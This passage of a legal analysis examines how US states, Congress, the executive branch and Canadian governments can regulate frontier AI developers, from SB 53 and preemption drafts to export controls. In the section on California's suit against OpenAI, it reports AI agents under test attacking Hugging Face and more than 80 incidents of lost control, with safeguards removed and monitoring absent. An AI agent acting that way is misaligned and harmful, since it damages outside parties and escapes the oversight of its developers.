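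The wording of a release ban would matter even more. A New York law against offering an unsafe model to New Yorkers has the same form as the pork law, and after Ross it should survive this argument even if the developer retrains the model for the whole country. If the law instead forbade a Texas company to offer the model to customers in Ohio, New York would be regulating a transaction unconnected to New York. California could go further because it could regulate what a company does in San Francisco, including making a model available to the world. Such a ban would also affect customers in Ohio.

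Developers can restrict a hosted model to customers in certain states, but they cannot restrict weights that anyone may download, so one state's ban on publishing weights is close to a ban on publishing them anywhere. A court that focused on the law's form would compare it with the pork case, but one that focused on what the developer could actually do might decide that the state had regulated the whole country.

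A law that survives the first two arguments can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a law that treats everyone alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, mainly to protect the reputation of Arizona fruit. The Court struck down the order, which would have required the grower to build a packing plant for about $200,000.

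SB 53 should pass this test comfortably. Its direct costs are mostly for writing documents and running a reporting system, and they are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Large developers were also already publishing similar frameworks voluntarily.

The result for a release ban is less certain, partly because *Pike* refers to *local* benefits. Suppose New York has a tenth of Tern's users, and its ban forces the developer to do the $10 million of extra safety work that cuts expected harm by $16 million nationwide. The country gains $6 million, but New York's share of the reduction in harm is only $1.6 million, so the burden is more than six times the local benefit. On a literal reading of *Pike*, a court would count the law's costs in all fifty states but its benefits only in New York. This undervalues a state safety law whose benefits go mostly to other states.

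Judges rarely make this calculation, and in 2008 the Supreme Court remarked that state laws frequently survive the test. Judges look more closely when states impose different requirements on equipment that crosses state lines. Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, and in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) the Court struck down the Illinois rule. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), it rejected Iowa's ban on certain long trucks because the state failed to prove that they were more dangerous than shorter ones. A state that banned an AI model would need test results to show the danger. It would also have trouble defending the ban if another state required something incompatible.

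In *Ross*, six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* balancing test, while three, including Gorsuch, thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral aims such as the welfare of pigs. The pork producers lost by five votes to four, but five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. A developer that had to retrain a model to comply with a state law could probably allege one too, but it would then have to prove that the burden clearly exceeded the law's benefit.

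The best argument for state power is that Congress can override any of these laws at any time. If a court strikes down a state rule while no federal one exists, judges rather than legislators have decided that the country will have no rule. A state that bans dangerous models also has a more conventional interest than California had in the treatment of pigs in Iowa, because it is protecting its residents' lives.

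However, Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in Ross that large states could use access to their markets to impose their policies on the rest of the country. This concern is stronger for AI than for pork. Farmers can keep some of their pigs in larger pens for the Californian market, but a developer is unlikely to train a second frontier model for New York, so voters in other states would live with a decision they had no part in. But the pork producers made much the same argument and lost. A state ban confined to sales within the state is therefore probably valid if the evidence of danger is strong, and a law that only requires disclosure is much less likely to be struck down.

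### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

Disclosure laws raise a different constitutional problem because they make companies speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A state usually needs a much stronger justification to require other kinds of disclosure.

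The federal appeals court that covers California has applied this limit to technology companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it reached a similar conclusion about requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments would have gone to the state and not to the public, so keeping a report confidential does not by itself remove the objection.

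SB 53 requires developers to publish some plain facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. It also requires a summary of catastrophic risk, which calls for judgment on questions that experts dispute, so a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to express an opinion. The danger may even lie in the words a model produces, such as instructions for making a weapon, which brings the case closer to *NetChoice*. California can answer that developers choose their own thresholds, describe only their own products and are reporting on physical danger, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. California's argument seems stronger, but the line between a fact about a product and an opinion about it is not settled.

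The AI company xAI raised a related objection about trade secrets in December 2025, when it sued to block another California law, which requires generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less open to this objection because it lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

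### General law and California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also act against a developer without any AI statute. On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court after AI agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities end a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

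The suit targets OpenAI's conduct during development. Bonta alleges that, before any release, the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed safeguards during experiments and failed to monitor its agents. He also alleges that it misled customers and the public about its precautions, which is a familiar claim against sellers of any product. SB 53 does not preclude such suits, because its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A gap in its definition of a critical safety incident therefore does not protect a developer from the Unfair Competition Law.

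The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes a case about deployment, in which the state alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT and marketed it to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The same kinds of general law can thus apply to both the development and the deployment of a model.

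Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits. The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each were one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would be about $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted each misleading statement to a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, partly under the same law California is using against OpenAI.

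The court orders that Bonta wants may matter more than the money. A judge could tell OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its tests. The company would be very unlikely to run a separate research program for customers in other states, so the order would in effect regulate its development work for the whole country. The dormant commerce clause is a small obstacle because OpenAI is a San Francisco company.

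An order of this kind would bind only OpenAI. The company's spokesperson objected that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Four advocacy groups have filed a broader suit, which names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). Private parties cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but the Unfair Competition Law allows some private suits for court orders.

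Under general law, legislators do not have to predict the next kind of accident, but developers get little warning of what they must do, and a judge without technical staff has to decide how a laboratory should run its tests. Nuisance law is especially unpredictable. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. The California precedent helps Bonta, but the paint makers had sold a finished product to the public, whereas the agents in his case were still being tested.

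## How the US government can override or pressure the states

States have so much authority over frontier AI largely because Congress has not legislated. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. By early December 2026, Congress had rejected one broad attempt to stop state AI laws, and members were discussing narrower ones. Meanwhile, President Trump's administration had used lawsuits and funding threats against the states.

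### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress can state in a statute which state laws it displaces, which lawyers call express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. Courts must interpret such clauses, and a small change in wording can determine whether many state laws survive. Judges used to presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so. In 2016 the Supreme Court declined to apply that presumption to express preemption clauses, so states cannot rely on courts to read an ambiguous clause about AI in their favor.

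Even without a preemption clause, courts infer field preemption when federal law regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. Radiation safety at nuclear plants is one such field, but its limits are open to argument. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court let California halt new nuclear plants because the state gave an economic reason, that there was nowhere to put the waste. If Congress gave a specialized agency detailed control over frontier models, states might likewise have to justify their own laws on grounds other than catastrophic risk.

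Under conflict preemption, a state law gives way if nobody can obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Obstruction is much harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it allowed a suit over a boat motor without a propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to. A federal decision not to regulate therefore doesn't override state law unless it amounts to a decision that nobody should regulate. There is still very little federal law on frontier models for a state to obstruct.

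### Why an executive order displaces no state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, but not executive orders, which tell federal agencies how to use the powers they already have. In 2005 President George W. Bush directed state courts to review the convictions of certain Mexican citizens, as the International Court of Justice had required. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not force the state to comply, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that power.

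Agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only on subjects Congress has put under their authority. A president who wants to displace SB 53 without a new act of Congress therefore needs an existing statute that covers AI models, or a court ruling that SB 53 violates the Constitution.

### Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures

Congress may not tell a state which laws to pass. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), which arose when New Jersey tried to legalize sports betting despite a 1992 federal act that barred most states from authorizing it. The Court struck down the ban, though it held that Congress may regulate bettors and casinos directly. It also held that a federal provision preempts state law only if it regulates private actors.

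A ban on state AI laws with no federal rules in their place comes close to what the Court struck down in *Murphy*. Its supporters can point to the airline act, which is also worded as an order to states, but which the Court explained gives airlines a right to choose their fares and routes. By the same reasoning, a moratorium would give developers a right to build models free of state control. Opponents can answer that Congress would be creating this right only to stop states from legislating. No court has decided the question for AI. A statute that puts federal duties on the same developers avoids most of the risk of being struck down, so supporters of preemption have a constitutional as well as a political reason to offer such duties.

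### Conditions on federal money

Congress can also pay states to do things it cannot order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such a condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and it must leave the state a real choice. South Dakota risked less than half of 1 percent of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states that refused to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, risked losing all their federal Medicaid money. The Court ruled that this was coercion, because a typical state would have lost more than 10 percent of its budget.

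The condition also has to come from Congress. During Trump's first term, several federal appeals courts stopped his administration from withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized the condition.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban covered development and deployment but exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the ban, identified five areas of state law at risk, including children's online safety and governments' own use of AI.

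Senate rules limit this kind of budget bill to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on new federal money for AI and broadband infrastructure. Late in the negotiations, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt some laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Blackburn then withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

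Republicans tried again that November by seeking to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*). That attempt failed too. Jung argues that preemption requires a compromise between the parties because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Executive Order 14365

The administration had meanwhile begun to use federal money to pressure the states. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants. Jenner & Block warned in *What's Next for State AI Regulation* that this could discourage states such as California and New York from legislating.

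On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which expanded the campaign. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, describes the order's aim as discouraging state rules that conflict with the administration's lighter approach. Trump directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. He also asked for a bill to preempt state law, but said it should not override child safety laws, among others. The White House released a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the framework changed no one's legal duties.

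The Commerce Department's list was meant to guide the task force's lawsuits, and states on it could lose access to billions of dollars in broadband funding, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the department had still not published the list as of May.

The funding threat is legally weak. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to connect homes and businesses to the internet and attached no condition about AI laws. The administration argues that conflicting state rules slow the growth of AI services that use these networks, but that connection is much looser than the one between a drinking age and safe highways. The threat can still influence a legislature that wants to avoid years in court, but it did not stop New York or Illinois, whose governors signed frontier AI laws after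 Trump issued the order.

### What the Justice Department has done in court

The task force began work in January 2026. Its founding memo, as summarized in JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, lists these grounds for suing states: interference with interstate commerce, conflict with federal law, and any other theory the Attorney General finds appropriate. The Justice Department's first case relied on one of these other theories.

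xAI sued Colorado on April 9 over the state's original AI Act, and the department joined the suit on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports that the federal government had never before joined a case against a state AI law. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, arguing that the act compelled and authorized discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The reasoning is that a company can prevent unequal outcomes only by taking those characteristics into account.

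Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, Jenner & Block reports. The federal suit may have hastened the legislature's decision in May to replace the act with a narrower one, but industry had opposed the original from the start. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported in late October that the litigation over what remained was continuing. The administration kept criticizing the old act after its repeal. According to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), a federal proposal in July against state AI laws specifically mentioned the act.

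In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota law on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views, rather than becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because he found that xAI had waited too long, suing nearly three months after the governor signed it, and faced no irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not decide whether the law was likely to violate the First Amendment, and xAI appealed on September 4.

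Neither case concerned a frontier AI law, and neither had produced a ruling on the constitutional questions by late October. The discrimination argument would not work against SB 53, which requires nothing about unequal outcomes. Free speech objections to compelled disclosure threaten that law more seriously, but a developer can raise them without help from the Justice Department.

### The Great American AI Act

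On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered the kind of compromise that the moratorium lacked. The draft would create federal duties for frontier developers and, for three years, bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

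The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States would keep their laws on activities at or after deployment, their general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights, and suits under common law, which is law built up through judges' decisions. Someone in Illinois injured by a flaw in Tern could still sue the developer, even if the flaw originated in training.

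In exchange, Congress would adopt much of what the states have already enacted. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent organization to check both its compliance and whether its precautions are adequate. CAISI, the federal center that already evaluates models, would license these organizations and could revoke their licenses. The maximum fine would be $1 million per day, whereas SB 53's is $1 million per violation. A 30-day breach could cost $30 million under the draft, but perhaps only $1 million in California if the court treated it as one violation.

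The draft adopts California's deadlines for incident reports, which are looser than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois set. Trahan's office lists all three states' laws among those the draft would "federalize." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

States would lose the power to make these rules but keep a role in enforcing them. Their attorneys general could obtain incident reports and audits and sue for breaches of the federal standard. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office presents this as a safeguard against a federal government that neglects its job.

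The best argument for the exchange is that a federal agency could do some of this work better. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects auditors in Illinois to compete by being lenient, because the state lets developers choose and pay them and gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. CAISI, whose authorized budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, could set standards for auditors' independence and for the audits. Bullock also points to xAI's safety framework, which is so general that readers learn little from it but which still satisfies SB 53. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents.

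He finds gaps in the federal duties too. A developer would have to hire an auditor and open its records, but it might not have to do anything if the auditor found its precautions inadequate. The draft would protect employees who report violations of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Trahan's office has said it may fix both gaps.

### How much state law the draft would displace

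Bullock considers the preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. He expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, while federal law prevented states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, so federal law preempted it. California won its later case about pig pens because Congress had passed no law on the subject. A state ban on selling unsafe models might therefore be valid today but preempted once the Act took effect.

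*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, calls the clause extremely narrow. The missing word is "model," which the draft defines as the set of weights, separate from the chatbots and hiring tools that companies build around it. Only a few companies train major models, while a great many people build applications on them. Most state AI laws concern the applications, and a company can usually comply by changing prompts, filters or account settings without changing the weights.

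| State law | Bullock | *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Displaced | Displaced |
| California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Displaced | Displaced in part |
| Colorado's replacement law on decisions about people | Almost certainly displaced | Mostly survives |
| Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Displaced | Survives |
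| Idaho's law on the safety of chatbots | Uncertain | Survives |

The reply is more convincing about Colorado. That law mainly regulates how businesses treat the people they make decisions about, and few of those businesses train models. Trahan's office also lists laws on child sexual abuse material among those the draft would preserve, which supports the reply's reading of the Texas ban. But the same document lists part of California's SB 942 among the laws the draft would preempt. That law requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their AI generates, which regulates a product after its release. If the draft's sponsor thinks it covers such a law, a court might too.

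Bullock's concern about function remains where the only way to comply is to train the model differently. The developer of a hosted chatbot can add a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the filter. A state rule against publishing the weights of a model that gives such instructions would therefore in practice be a rule about training.

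Several of the proposals that are hardest to classify today would stay hard to classify under the draft. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would probably be overridden, because a model designing its successor is part of development. New York's original ban on unsafe releases would be contestable. Development under the draft includes a developer's decision about whether a model is safe enough to release, but the draft preserves state laws on "distribution" and "offering." A state rule on the Illinois firm's fine-tuning of Tern would also be contestable, because the draft lists fine-tuning as development but preserves state laws on what happens after a model's deployment.

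The draft's effect on general laws is also not entirely clear. It spares laws of general applicability, which should protect California's suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found that courts have hardly considered what that phrase means for AI.

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states have urged Congress to reject preemption. In their letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), they object that the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. The objection is wrong about frontier developers, on whom the draft imposes several duties, but largely right about smaller developers. A company that trained a model on copyrighted books and earned $50 million a year would be free of state rules on model development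 and subject to few federal ones. The sponsors intend some of this gap, because they want to spare startups the cost of California's disclosures on training data.

The three-year limit reduces the danger that Congress will lock in a mistake, because states could enforce their laws again if Congress did not renew the clause. Three years is still a long time in AI. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, the computing needed for a given ability would fall about 216-fold in that time. The Commerce Department could update key definitions by regulation, but no state could add a new duty. Bullock thinks losing these future laws matters more than losing existing ones.

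### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Two later proposals would let the federal government stop a model's release, which neither the House draft nor any state frontier law does. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the senators had published no text, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

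On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates found the bill too weak. Anthropic said that the clause overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the clause.

| | Great American AI Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's bill |
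|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of developers | Published frameworks, incident reports and audits by licensed organizations | Duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks; tests still in dispute | Evaluators, who need no license |
| Power to block a release | No separate power; attorneys general can ask a court to stop violations | Government can block a model; the company can challenge this in court | Government must show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
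| State laws | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides state AI laws; exact scope unknown | Overrides some state laws; clause under revision |
| Last reported stage | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Unpublished draft, September 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |

The Senate draft would require a company to persuade a judge to lift a block on its model, which could stay off the market in the meantime. Anthropic's bill would instead require the government to take its evidence to court, and the model could be on sale while it did so. An imminent risk is hard to prove before anyone has used a model. In exchange for losing their own laws, states would get a much stronger federal regulator from the Senate draft than from Anthropic's bill.

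None of the three had become law by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control. Even in June, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the House draft unlikely to pass, partly because leading House Democrats opposed it. A federal law remains possible because many state officials want one. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive framework on AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

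### Federal control of releases without preemption

While Congress debated, the administration gained considerable control over frontier models by other means. In early June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, calling for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the president could not have lawfully imposed one without congressional authority.

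Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its statutory export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with unusual cyberattack abilities. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Anthropic could not easily sort a public service's users by nationality, so in practice it had to withdraw the model from everyone, Bullock writes. The order also covered Mythos 5, a closely related model, according to PYMNTS.

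*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore both models on July 1. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had agreed, under pressure from the administration, to release GPT-5.6 at first only to government-vetted customers. The agreement was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

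The administration reportedly finalized the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A watchdog group then sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime," according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

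This system can respond quickly to a dangerous model, which neither the courts nor the state legislatures have managed to do. But a company cannot know in advance what standard it has to meet. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts beforehand. Bullock argues that export law was not written for such decisions and that Anthropic got no fair hearing under it, which he considers a reason for Congress to act soon.

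None of this displaces state law. An export control forbids certain transfers and does not give a developer a federal right to sell a model in the United States, so New York could still restrict a model that the Commerce Department had cleared. But one federal decision cut off customers in every state from two models, and state regulators had no formal role in it. They also have no right to see the federal government's test results, which they would need to defend their own release ban in court.

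## Canada: sorting a law by its main purpose

A Canadian province, unlike New York, must be able to tie any law regulating a developer to a subject that the constitution gives it. The federal Parliament must also tie its laws to a power in the constitution. Sections 91 and 92 of the Constitution Act, 1867 contain the two main lists of subjects, and Parliament also has power over whatever the lists leave out. No court has decided which list covers the development of AI models, so predictions rest on cases about other subjects, including securities, genetic tests and carbon prices.

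### Pith and substance

Canadian courts classify a law by its main purpose and effect, which lawyers call its "pith and substance." A judge first asks what problem the legislators were trying to solve, and then how the law changes people's rights and duties. The judge then describes the law in a phrase and looks for the head of power that covers it. If that power belongs to the level of government that enacted the law, the law is valid even if it has side effects on subjects that belong to the other level.

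Much depends on how a judge words the law's main purpose. Suppose Parliament required developers to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. One judge might say the law's purpose is to prevent mass killings, which is a matter for federal criminal law. Another might say its purpose is to set quality standards for software, which sounds like provincial business regulation.

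Judges don't have to accept legislators' own description of a law's purpose. Nova Scotia once banned abortions outside hospitals and presented the ban as protection for its public health system. In *R. v. Morgentaler* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada concluded that the province was really trying to suppress conduct it considered immoral. Only Parliament may do that, so the Court struck down the ban. A province that banned an AI model because terrorists might use it would run a similar risk of having its law struck down.

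Courts can uphold a provision that would be invalid alone if it is part of a larger valid scheme. In *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989), the Court upheld a federal right to sue over anticompetitive conduct. Private lawsuits are normally a provincial matter, but this right helped enforce a valid competition law. A valid federal AI law could probably let injured people sue developers on the same basis.

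### Overlap and paramountcy

Although the lists are exclusive, each level may regulate a different aspect of the same activity. Parliament makes dangerous driving a crime, for example, while the provinces decide who gets a driver's license. Benoît Pelletier, a law professor and former Quebec minister, argued in Policy Options that both levels may likewise regulate AI, up to a point.

If valid federal and provincial laws conflict, the federal law prevails under the doctrine of paramountcy. The provincial law has no effect where the two conflict, but it applies again if Parliament repeals the federal law. Courts find a conflict when it is impossible to obey both laws, or when the provincial law frustrates the purpose of the federal one.

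Courts usually uphold a provincial rule that is stricter than the federal one. Federal law once allowed shops to display tobacco, while Saskatchewan banned displays wherever people under 18 could enter. In *Rothmans, Benson & Hedges v. Saskatchewan* (2005), the Supreme Court found no conflict. A shop could obey both laws by hiding its tobacco or keeping minors out, and Parliament had not meant to give shops a right to display tobacco.

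By the same reasoning, an Ontario rule requiring incident reports within 72 hours would probably remain valid alongside a federal deadline of 15 days. Canadian courts do not infer from a detailed federal law that Parliament meant to exclude provincial laws from the field, whereas US courts sometimes draw that inference about Congress. A federal AI law would therefore normally set minimum requirements that provinces could exceed. Parliament could try to prevent stricter provincial rules by saying clearly that companies have a right to the longer deadline, but it would need a head of power for that too. A federal law that did nothing but ban provincial AI laws, like the moratorium on state AI laws that the US Senate rejected in 2025, would almost certainly be invalid, because its main purpose would be to stop the provinces from using their own powers.

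### Trade and commerce

Section 91(2) gives Parliament power over "The Regulation of Trade and Commerce." Administrative Law Matters' *Regulatory Authority in Canada* explains that courts have read these words narrowly since 1881, because a literal reading would leave the provinces little of their power over property and civil rights. Parliament may regulate trade that crosses provincial or national borders, and trade in general where this affects the whole country.

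The federal power over cross-border trade is a poor basis for licensing AI developers. In 1916 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, rejected a federal licensing system for insurance companies because it would have kept an unlicensed company from doing business even in its own province. Courts have also struck down national product standards. In *Dominion Stores* (1980), a dealer had sold apples under a grade name that both provincial and federal law defined. The Supreme Court struck down the federal standard by five votes to four because it applied to sales within a single province.

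Parliament has a stronger claim to regulate imports. In *Caloil* (1971), the Court let it restrict where companies could sell foreign oil, even within a province, because the restriction was an integral part of controlling imports. Tern comes from San Francisco, so Parliament might be able to set conditions for offering it to Canadians, though no court has decided whether access to a model over the internet counts as an import. Such conditions would not bind a Toronto developer whose customers were all in Ontario.

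For trade in general, the Court in *General Motors* listed five signs that a law belongs to Parliament. The list is not exhaustive, and a law need not show every sign.

| Sign of a valid federal law | In favor of a law on frontier models | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of a general regulatory scheme | Duties, inspections and penalties would form one | A single isolated duty might not |
| An agency oversees the scheme continuously | Parliament could create a regulator | A minister who also promotes the industry is a weaker overseer |
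| It concerns trade as a whole, not one industry | Companies in almost every industry use the models | The duties would bind only a few developers |
| The provinces could not enact it, alone or together | Any province could later leave a joint scheme | Ontario can already regulate a developer in Toronto |
| Leaving out one province would endanger the scheme elsewhere | Developers could move there, and a stolen model works anywhere | Some duties, such as labeling AI products, work one province at a time |

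Two opinions on securities show how much the scope of a law matters. In 2011 the Court rejected a federal plan to regulate the whole securities industry. It accepted that some risks to national markets could be a federal concern, and that the provinces could not reliably control those risks together because any province might withdraw. But the plan also covered everyday matters, including the competence of securities professionals, which the provinces had long regulated. In 2018 the Court unanimously approved a much narrower draft that dealt mainly with threats to the stability of the financial system and left daily regulation to the provinces.

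A federal law confined to catastrophic risk, like California's SB 53, would resemble the 2018 draft. Federal rules on bias in hiring software would look more like the 2011 plan. Prime Minister Mark Carney has himself drawn the comparison with finance, but at the international level. He wants a global "technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board, according to The Canadian Press's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

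The comparison with bank failure has a weakness as a legal argument. A bank failure spreads through markets, so preventing one regulates trade. A model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens lives first and trade only as a consequence, so criminal law is the more natural basis for regulating it.

### Criminal law

A federal criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty and a criminal law purpose, such as protecting public security, health or morality. It can still be quite elaborate. In 2000 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a national system of gun licenses and registration because guns are dangerous and the system was meant to protect the public. In *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997), five of nine judges upheld an act under which federal ministers assess substances and restrict the toxic ones. A law requiring a license to train frontier models, or tests before their release, could have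 a similar structure. But in 2010 a divided Court rejected many detailed federal rules on fertility treatment, which it saw as regulating medical practice.

It is unclear how serious a danger must be before Parliament can use its criminal law power. The Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or its results, as a condition of a contract or service. The Supreme Court upheld the act by five votes to four in 2020, but the majority disagreed on the reasons. Three judges thought Parliament could act on a reasoned fear of harm to privacy, equality or health. Two relied on health alone, because people who fear discrimination may avoid useful tests. The four dissenters thought the act mainly regulated contracts, especially for insurance and employment, which fall under provincial authority. The federal government itself had argued that the act was invalid.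 *Regulating AI in Canada* (Scassa, 2023) cites this split as evidence of how hard it is to find constitutional authority over new technological risks.

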